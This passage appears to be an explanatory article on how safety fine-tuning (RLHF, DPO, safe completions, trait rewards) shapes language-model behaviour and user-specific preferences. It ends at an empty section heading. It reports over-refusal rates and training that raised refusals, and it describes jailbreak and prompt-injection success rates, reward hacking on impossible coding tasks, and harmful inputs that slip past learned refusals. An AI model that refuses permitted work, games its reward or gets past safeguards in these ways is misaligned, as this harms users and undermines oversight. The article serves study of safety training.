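# Safety Fine-Tuning of Language Models and the Preferences of Individual Users

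## What are safety fine-tuning and user-specific preferences?

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that aims to make harmful or unwanted replies less likely. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well, which produces a base model. They then put the base model through post-training, further stages that turn it into an assistant able to follow instructions, write code and decline certain requests. Safety fine-tuning is part of post-training, and developers usually apply it once, using the same standard for all users.

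A user-specific preference is what one identifiable user wants from a reply when other users reasonably want something else. Safety fine-tuning and user-specific preferences are related because a model learns both what to refuse and how to talk from the same data, which consists of judgements about which of two replies is better. A single score can therefore combine a judgement about danger with one about tone.

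Suppose three people ask an assistant, in the same words, how long a person can safely fast. One is an endurance athlete planning a training block, another is recovering from an eating disorder, and the third has no special circumstances but wants blunt answers without padding. A good reply for one of them could be poor or even dangerous for another.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that has been through post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Given the fasting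 question, a base model might continue with more questions about fasting, or with something like a forum post, including whatever advice such posts tend to contain.

The classic route from one to the other dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. People write good replies to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to predict those replies word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning.
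2. The resulting model produces several replies to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that people chose.
3. The assistant generates fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

According to Lambert, training InstructGPT took roughly 10,000 written examples, 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The effect was large for so little data. Labellers preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

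Comparisons add something that written examples lack. An example shows the model one reply to imitate, whereas a comparison also marks a reply to avoid, and avoidance is most of what safety training is after. The developer includes requests for dangerous help among the prompts, and the judges prefer the reply that declines or answers safely. The judges need not be human. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has the model critique and revise its own responses against written principles, as Fortune (2026) reported, instead of relying on human feedback alone. The current set of principles is a single long document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model. (Many products also run separate filters over requests and replies. Those are not fine-tuning, though a user cannot easily tell a filter's refusal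 from the model's own.)

Training recipes have grown considerably since 2022. Tülu 3 used about a million written examples and a million comparisons, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and distil them into one; according to Lambert, Kimi K3 used nine. The most advanced developers do not publish their full recipes, so outsiders can't say exactly where safety data enters or how much is used. Learning from comparisons is still a core part of training, and its mathematics is short enough to follow in full.

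### How comparisons become scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of pairwise choice:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two replies to the same request, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, and P is the probability that a judge picks a. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the score gap z = r(a) − r(b) into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. P depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

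Developers typically build the reward model by taking a language model, adding a small layer that outputs a single number, and training the combined model so that the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula.

Suppose judges compare two answers to the fasting question, a careful general answer and a detailed protocol for a long fast, and 88% of the judgements favour the careful one. The reward model learns a gap of 2. This result could arise because every judge leans towards caution but sometimes wavers, or because 88% of the judges always want caution and the other 12% always want the protocol. If the developer pools the judgements without recording who made them, the formula fits both cases equally well.

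### What the training maximises

In the reinforcement learning step, the developer looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply y given a request x. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, the average score over training requests and the replies the policy generates to them. The starting policy, π₀, is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over replies from the new policy, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the new probability of each reply divided by its old probability. It is zero when the two policies agree completely. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly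 the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model's scores are accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from. Optimizing too hard for the score produces text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert mentions long, confident, unhelpful answers and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. Most implementations in 2026 still include the penalty.

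This problem has an exact solution:

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new policy, π₁, is the starting policy, π₀, reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies to the request, makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove that π₁ is the best policy, we divide the objective by β, flip its sign so that the task becomes a minimisation, and move the reward inside the logarithm. This leaves the divergence between π and π₁, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π₁.

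Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting policy answers the fasting question with the detailed protocol 20% of the time and the careful answer 80% of the time, and that the careful answer scores 2 points higher. At β = 1, the protocol's share falls to 3.3%. At β = 0.5, which penalizes moving away from the starting policy less, it falls to about 0.5%, and at β = 4 it falls only to 13%. Under the exact solution, any reply the starting policy could give keeps some probability, however badly it scores, but real training only approximates that solution.

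Computing Z(x) directly is hopeless, since it runs over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, and the Z term is the same for both replies to a request, so Z cancels. The resulting training rule needs only the two policies and the recorded comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen reply, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected one. This method, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model and no generation of replies during training. The paper tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and developers later used it in far larger ones, including Llama 3 Instruct and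 Tülu 3. DPO has the same objective as the older method, so it also misses whatever the comparisons leave out.

### Three senses of narrowing

People often describe safety fine-tuning as narrowing what a model does. The word covers three separate changes.

One change is a drop in the rate of unwanted replies. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 harmful requests harmfully before training and 20 after it, its harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, has dropped from 40% to 2%. Most safety tests measure only this rate, and the reported reductions are often large.

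Another is a fall in the *variety of unwanted replies*. The failure rate is 2% whether the 20 remaining failures are versions of the same mistake or unrelated ones. Variety also doesn't necessarily fall with the rate. If two unwanted replies get the same low score, the reweighting reduces the probability of both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the starting policy.

The last is a fall in the *variety of all replies*, including harmless ones. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy among the known traits of models trained on human feedback, meaning that they concentrate their probability on a few likely answers. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, but how much it helps depends on β. Suppose the starting policy splits evenly between a warm and a blunt answer to the fasting question, and the warm one scores half a point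 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 62% of judgements would favour the warm answer. At β = 1, the trained policy would give the warm answer 62% of the time, matching the judges' split. At β = 0.1, it would do so 99.3% of the time, so a mild majority preference would nearly eliminate the blunt answer even though nobody judged it harmful.

Reducing the variety of a model's answers is sometimes desirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half its answers. For questions of fact, the aim is to concentrate on the best answer. This becomes a problem when there is no single best answer, and whether there is one depends on what sort of preference the judges were expressing.

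### Harms, disputes and tastes

Some replies, such as instructions for building a bomb, do harm that nearly everyone wants prevented. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that ethical disagreement is real but that people across cultures share a good deal, such as a dislike of manipulation and a liking for respect. Where people agree this broadly, it makes sense to set a shared limit, a restriction that applies to every user regardless of their preferences.

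People disagree about what is right or safe in other content, not just about style. For example, some people think an assistant that frankly discusses drug doses or a long fast with an anonymous adult is providing useful information, while others think it is creating a hazard. A developer who picks one answer for everyone takes a side, though perhaps a defensible one. Lambert reports that since 2023 the industry has moved towards a narrower set of harms and towards balance on controversial issues, which suggests that developers came to think their early restrictions were too broad.

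Other preferences are just personal taste, such as whether responses are long or short, warm or curt, in bullet points or paragraphs. Different users can get different formats without anyone being wronged.

Developers' rules partly follow these divisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has fixed rules at the top level and, below them, defaults that users or developers can override. In a later account of the document, OpenAI contrasts a request for help with a bomb, where the hard limit should take priority, with a request to be roasted, where the user's wish should generally override the default against abuse. Disputed content is the hardest to place in this scheme, because someone has to decide whether each dispute belongs under the fixed rules or the adjustable defaults.

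How much people disagree varies with the task. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how the five most prolific annotators in a dataset judged paired summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of them differed from the rest on 49% of the pairs, and at least 30% of them went against the majority on 27%. Summaries are a mild subject, so these figures are a poor guide to disputes over safety, but they do show that people disagree even when little is at stake. The paper argues more broadly that tailoring replies to individuals is worth doing only where their preferences differ, because ordinary training can capture a preference that everyone shares.

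### A policy with and without the user

In the formulas above, the reward r(x, y) depends only on the request and the reply. Dong and colleagues describe the usual practice behind this, in which developers merge the annotators' choices, often by majority vote, and train one reward model on the result. For the same request, the resulting policy, π(y | x), has to give the athlete, the person in recovery and the person who likes bluntness the same probabilities for each reply. Its answers can vary at random, but not according to who is asking.

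The alternative adds a variable, u, for information about the user, such as an account number, a stored profile, earlier conversations or a set of past choices. The reward becomes r(x, y, u), and the policy becomes π(y | x, u), which is called a user-conditioned policy. Personalisation is the general name for any method that makes replies depend on who the user is. The optimisation need not change. Substituting the new reward into the exact solution gives the same form of reweighting, with different weights for each user.

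The two policies differ less in practice than in theory. If the athlete writes "I run marathons and my coach suggested this", the request includes information about the user, so a policy conditioned only on the request can respond to that information. An assistant can also ask a question before it answers. The difference matters most when people say nothing about themselves, which is likely on a sensitive subject.

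An assistant with the right information about each user can answer the fasting question well for all three. It gives the athlete detail about fluids, training load and warning signs. It gives the person who wants bluntness two or three plain sentences that include the essential warning, because a preference for brevity doesn't reduce the danger. It gives the person in recovery no target to aim for and encourages them to talk to whoever is treating them. Nearly everyone, including the athlete, would agree that an assistant should not coach someone with an eating disorder through a longer fast. People therefore widely agree that this is a harm, but whether it arises depends on a fact about the user that the request does not contain.

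That person's wishes are also harder to read than the others'. They may press for a number one evening, but on most other days be glad they didn't get one. Dong and colleagues note that people's choices are not perfectly stable even on ordinary questions, and suggest that consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A system that learns from past choices will also learn from those made on bad evenings. A profile that holds only "prefers blunt answers, often asks about fasting" fits the user who dislikes padding, but may fit the user in recovery just as well.

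## How much does safety fine-tuning reduce harmful and unwanted replies?

The best-known early result provides little evidence about harm. Labellers in 2022 preferred the small InstructGPT model to the much larger GPT-3, but they were judging replies as a whole and could prefer one just because it followed the request more closely. In the same year Anthropic named two separate aims in the title of a paper, *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. These aims conflict when a developer pushes either too far. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), too much emphasis on harmlessness makes a model refuse legitimate requests, while too much on helpfulness makes it leak unsafe detail.

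A harmful-response rate therefore means little alone, since a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. It needs to be read alongside the over-refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses requests that the developer's own rules allow. Refusing to tell the endurance athlete anything about fasting would probably count as over-refusal.

### Two rates in the system cards

Developers publish both rates in system cards, which report their tests of a new model. Anthropic tests its Claude models with one set of requests that break its usage policy and another set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In the 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of the harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor, Opus 4. The rate of harmful replies therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

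Two secondary accounts of later model cards give both rates for the same models. They are a commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, and the *Section 8* part of a third-party summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The harmful-response rates in the table are 100% minus the published shares of harmless replies.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate | Source |
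|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.13% | Anthropic; *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | 0.23% | *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.73% | 0.71% | *Section 8* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | 0.06% | *Section 8* |

Opus 4.5 answered fewer harmful requests than Opus 4.1 but refused more harmless ones. Mythos Preview would give more harmful replies than Opus 4.6 (about 216 versus 73 per 10,000 harmful requests) but refuse fewer harmless requests (6 versus 71 per 10,000). Which model did better depends on how bad the extra harmful replies were and how often each kind of request comes up, which these rates don't measure.

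Nearly all of Mythos Preview's extra failures were on requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had only just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests, and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. An overall rate is an average over categories that the developer picks, so adding one category can change which model looks safer. The new category may also explain the apparent rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

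Scores this close to perfect make further progress hard to see. Anthropic included harder sets of harmful and harmless requests in its system card for Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on these measures, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. But there is still a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests to its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more.

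OpenAI has also moved to harder tests. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it selected difficult conversations from real use that its existing models did not yet handle well, so it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Astra did as well as or better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these tests, and OpenAI reports that it both handles harmful requests more safely and helps more with legitimate ones.

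The largest recent gain is against jailbreaks, prompts that people or programs write to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would cut failures from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of such a gap can come from the way a developer builds the test. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If someone collects only the prompts on which the first model failed, the first model will score 0% on them and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in the Astra card. Attacker programs generated the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat past GPT models, so the company expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training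 data, which guards against Astra having practised on the same attacks but doesn't remove the bias against older models.

### What else changes between two releases

Even a fair test of two releases may not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because developers change several things at once. OpenAI ran most of its tests of Astra's replies without the filters used in its products, so those figures measure the model alone. Its tests of replies to users under 18 included the extra protections for minors. The public uses the whole system, in which trained refusals are one of several safeguards.

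A developer can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. A copy of Anthropic's card for two 2026 models, *Claude Fable 5*, describes some regressions in the models' replies to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with these by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and said it was working on a training fix for future releases. Someone who compared the app before and after that update would have seen safer replies that didn't come from fine-tuning.

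Removing the filters and the system prompt still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the make-up of its pretraining data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning. A more capable model may also be better at working out what the rules require.

Outside researchers can at least choose their own tests rather than rely on the developer's. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, gave 32 openly available models the same five sets of test requests, including many jailbreaks, and used one model to judge the replies. Models trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, were consistently less safe than the models they started from. Comparing a model with its starting point gives better evidence about the effects of training than comparing unrelated models,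 but in this case the training had weakened safety. To measure how much a safety method helps, researchers need two models that differ only in that method.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a pair. They wanted to replace the company's usual approach, in which a model learned to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable and then either complied in full or declined.

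That approach made behaviour depend heavily on wording. The paper gives the example of a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance, put in two ways to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. Both versions sought the same information, but o3 answered the neutral one in full, including recommended components, and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The problem is most serious with dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and are common in biology and computer security. If the only options are full compliance and refusal, the developer must either turn away students and researchers or risk giving dangerous details to someone who words a harmful request innocuously.

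The new method, which the paper calls safe completions, moves the judgement from the request to the reply. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward in two parts:

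r = h · s

Here s is the safety of the reply, from 0 (a severe violation of the developer's policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a workable alternative, so a good refusal can get a reasonable score.

Multiplying h and s, unlike averaging them, gives no reward to a reply with s = 0. With invented numbers, complete instructions for something dangerous might have h = 1 and s = 0, which average to 0.5 but multiply to 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would score 0.1, and a sound general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would score 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from the bare refusal and towards the explanation.

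However, a reply that adds some borderline detail can still score higher than the fully safe explanation. With h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, for example, its product is 0.63. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score drops near the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, which the developer has to set.

Both parts of the reward depend only on the request and the final reply, so the reward still has the form r(x, y) used in ordinary training. A detailed fasting protocol therefore gets the same score whether the athlete or the person in recovery asked for it.

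To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing, and generated four replies to each. A reasoning model marked every reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The two controlled models had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and amount of safety training, and differed only in the safety method.

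The safe-completion model was safer than the old model on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, largely because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. However, it gave unsafe replies slightly more often than the old model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild, which would fit a reward in which the gain from a little borderline detail can offset the penalty.

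They also compared two released models: o3, which was trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. These gains are larger than in the controlled pair, but they can't all be attributed to safe completions because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

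The judging model applied the same policy used in training, which could have favoured the new method. Yuan and colleagues therefore asked outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each comparison, without a policy to consult. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%; the rest were ties. In the released pair, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 85% of the old model's.

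On the cleanest evidence, changing the method raised safety by about three points and helpfulness by a good deal more. But both controlled models had received safety training, so the three points measure the effect of switching methods, not the full effect of safety fine-tuning. Measuring that would take a third model with the same general training but no safety training, which the experiment did not include. These reviewers also called about 10% of GPT-5's replies unsafe, while none of the Claude models in the table above failed on more than 2.2%. The prompts, judges and standards all differ, so the gap shouldn't be read as a ranking of the two companies.

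Yuan and colleagues also had a judging model, this time without showing it the policy, grade the remaining unsafe replies by the severity and likelihood of real harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

The share of failures that are severe can fall without the model becoming any safer. If 40 of a model's 100 failures are severe and it then adds 100 mild ones, the severe share halves, but the number of severe failures stays the same. The human ratings are more useful here because they cover all replies, not just the unsafe ones. The proportion of replies that reviewers put in the lowest safety category fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the released pair, which is good evidence that the new method reduces serious failures.

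None of this measures the variety of harmful replies, which can't be inferred from their rate or severity. The breakdown by category comes closest, as with Mythos Preview, whose failures clustered around drugs. To measure variety properly, researchers would need to collect harmful replies from before and after training, group them by what went wrong, and check whether whole groups had disappeared. This would be useful to developers because similar failures are presumably easier to fix than varied ones.

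### Rewarding broader traits

Safe completions rely on a written policy for each category of harm. A second OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tried a less direct approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They asked whether rewarding generally good conduct would also reduce kinds of misbehaviour that the training never mentioned.

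The researchers described fifteen traits, among them truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible outcomes. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields, including health, law, engineering and education. In one, a manager wants to change the firmware on 620 warehouse robots, most of them in the middle of a job, so that their lights look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good reply, and the reward depended on meeting them.

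These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The comparison model had the same starting point and amount of compute but was trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the comparison model.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 public and internal tests built independently of the training conversations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The tests cover deception, unsafe replies, the quality of health advice and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The other 14 gains could be noise.

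The model improved on 14 of the 16 tests that used data from real use, by an average of 3.6 points. These tests are probably the better guide to what users would notice, and the gain on them is well under half the headline figure.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested how widely the effect generalized. In one run, the 5% was all health conversations, and they tested the model only outside health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On a test of whether a model cheats when given impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. Its score on a broad test of misaligned answers rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance. In another run, they left out all health and science conversations, and scores on health tests still went up. In their summary for OpenAI's research blog, they say the transfer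 from health surprised them at first. This transfer mirrors an earlier finding that training a model on bad health advice makes it misbehave in unrelated areas.

To help determine what caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The improvement evidently came mostly from the reward rather than the conversations. Few studies of safety training separate these two effects so clearly.

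The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, and two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. The trait-trained model also gained 7.1 points on a programming benchmark. Such a large gain in an area the traits hardly touch could mean that this run happened to go well, though better conduct might conceivably also make a model a better programmer.

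The training raised the refusal rate on the tests of conduct from 13.2% to 23.9%. Many of those tests contain requests that a model should decline, so some of the increase is welcome. In everyday conversations, where the case for more refusals is weaker, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Both rates are low, but the difference would amount to 12,000 more refusals per million such conversations.

Refusals do not explain most of the improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the cases where both models had answered, and the trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 tests. (This leaves out the requests that only one model refused, which may well be the hardest ones.)

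In one of the paper's examples, a user is stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, within the week. The user will be home alone, says no doctor is needed, and wants calm films. The comparison model lists some films. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to arrange a gradual reduction with a doctor or pharmacist, and then suggests films for someone already on a supervised plan. Hardly anyone would prefer the comparison model's reply, even though it follows the user's stated wishes.

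In the other example, a user gets itchy eyes and mild congestion every spring and asks for a definite answer without a list of possibilities. The comparison model answers that it is classic hay fever. The trait-trained model replies that the pattern most strongly fits hay fever, adds that it can't diagnose anyone for certain online, and compares the likelihood of an infection. This reply is better calibrated, but it isn't what the user asked for, and little was at stake. The paper presents the trait-trained model's replies in both examples as improvements. Its scores don't separately count users who wanted the shorter answer and would have been safe with it.

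## Why do unwanted behaviours remain after safety fine-tuning?

Some harmful replies remain even after very successful training, as the training objective implies. In its exact solution, given earlier, a low score makes a reply rarer but never impossible.

Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 10% before training, and training lowers its reward by 5 relative to the alternatives, with β = 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the reply by e^(−5), reducing them from 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, to about 0.00075. The new probability is about 0.075%. The reply is more than 130 times rarer, but the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 independent samples is still 1 − (1 − 0.00075)^1000, or about 53%.

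*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains two ways to eliminate an unwanted reply in theory, but neither is much use to a developer. First, if the starting policy gives a reply zero probability, the KL penalty keeps it at zero. However, base models learn from so much text that they give most harmful replies at least a small probability. Second, as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies among those the starting policy could give. But a tiny β removes the protection against errors in the reward model.

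Reducing the probability of the harmful reply to nearly zero is also difficult. At β = 1, a probability of one in a billion would require a reward gap of about 18.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges with that gap would pick the harmful reply about once in 110 million comparisons, and no developer collects enough judgements to measure that. The developer could instead keep the gap at 5 and lower β to 0.27, but this would strengthen the effect of every other preference too. For example, a half-point preference for warm answers over blunt ones would give warm answers an 86% share, up from 62% at β = 1.

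Real training won't match these figures exactly, but the general picture fits what researchers find when they sample from trained models many times. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it as tilting the base policy while preserving it.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer who tested the model in the example on 1,000 requests would have a 47% chance of seeing no harmful reply. The released model might handle millions of such requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at that scale from a small test.

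A single reply shows only whether the model misbehaved on that occasion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Many prompts that nearly always got a refusal turned out to have a small elicitation probability rather than none. If a model gives one reply to each of n prompts, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is:

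1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When every p is the same, this is the calculation that gave 53%. In practice the values differ enormously, and much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous prompts. A larger deployment is likely to include worse prompts than any in the test, so forecasting the risk requires estimating how bad they will be.

The researchers turned each prompt's elicitation probability, p, into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst of 100 prompts elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 prompts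 does so once in 1,000. The constant is then 0.75, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 2%.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, using machine-written prompts seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

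Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the many other ways of conveying the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

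The method also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for ordinary users, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people trying to cause harm adapt to what the model does. They also did not test forecasts at the scale of a real product, since their largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed, so a developer can't remove it by finding and patching only the worst prompts.

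Tests of current models also show that risk accumulates over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all attempts were independent and equally risky, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. The real averages are probably somewhat higher, because some scenarios are riskier than others.

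### What training changes inside the model

Most of the evidence from open models suggests that safety fine-tuning leaves the model able to produce harmful replies but usually stops it from doing so.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied this with a small network and an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, because neither is dangerous alone. Designing a bicycle is fine, and so is giving the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. The researchers first trained the network to carry out all the tasks, then trained it to give an empty answer to the unsafe combinations. For the second step they used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which directly lowers the probability of unwanted answers).

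They compared the network's weights before and after this step. Suppose W is the matrix of weights in one layer, ΔW is the change from safety training, and a is the vector of activations (the network's internal numbers for a given input) that enters the layer. After training, the layer computes:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost as before. For unsafe inputs, ΔWa was larger and pointed mostly in directions that W alone could not produce. The activations therefore formed two clusters, one for safe inputs and one for unsafe. To check that ΔW caused the refusals, the researchers scaled it up and down. A larger multiple made the network refuse unsafe inputs more reliably and barely changed its behaviour on safe ones.

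This explains one kind of remaining failure. Jain and colleagues examined harmful inputs that still got harmful answers and found that their activations were very similar to those of safe inputs. The weight changes from fine-tuning hardly affected these inputs, and the network processed them like any other task. The network could still carry out unsafe tasks, and the safeguard worked only for inputs it had learned to recognise.

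The boundary between safe and unsafe is much clearer in the artificial language than in ordinary speech. Jain and colleagues ran similar analyses on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, openly available models from Meta, and again found separate clusters. However, they used only 500 safe and unsafe instructions, which they wrote to resemble the artificial ones. A question about fasting would be harder to classify, because the same words can come from the athlete or from the person in recovery.

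Later work casts doubt on how separate the safety mechanism is. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, searched five open models for a *subspace* (a limited set of directions in the weights or activations) that governs safety alone, and found none. Directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations.

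The two results are partly compatible, because a change in weights can affect unsafe inputs more than safe ones on average and still overlap with the directions the model uses for everything else. But this overlap suggests that engineers may not be able to preserve safety by finding the part of the network responsible for it and freezing that part while training the rest. If no such part exists, further training on almost anything could disturb the model's safety.

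### Refusals that depend on the opening words

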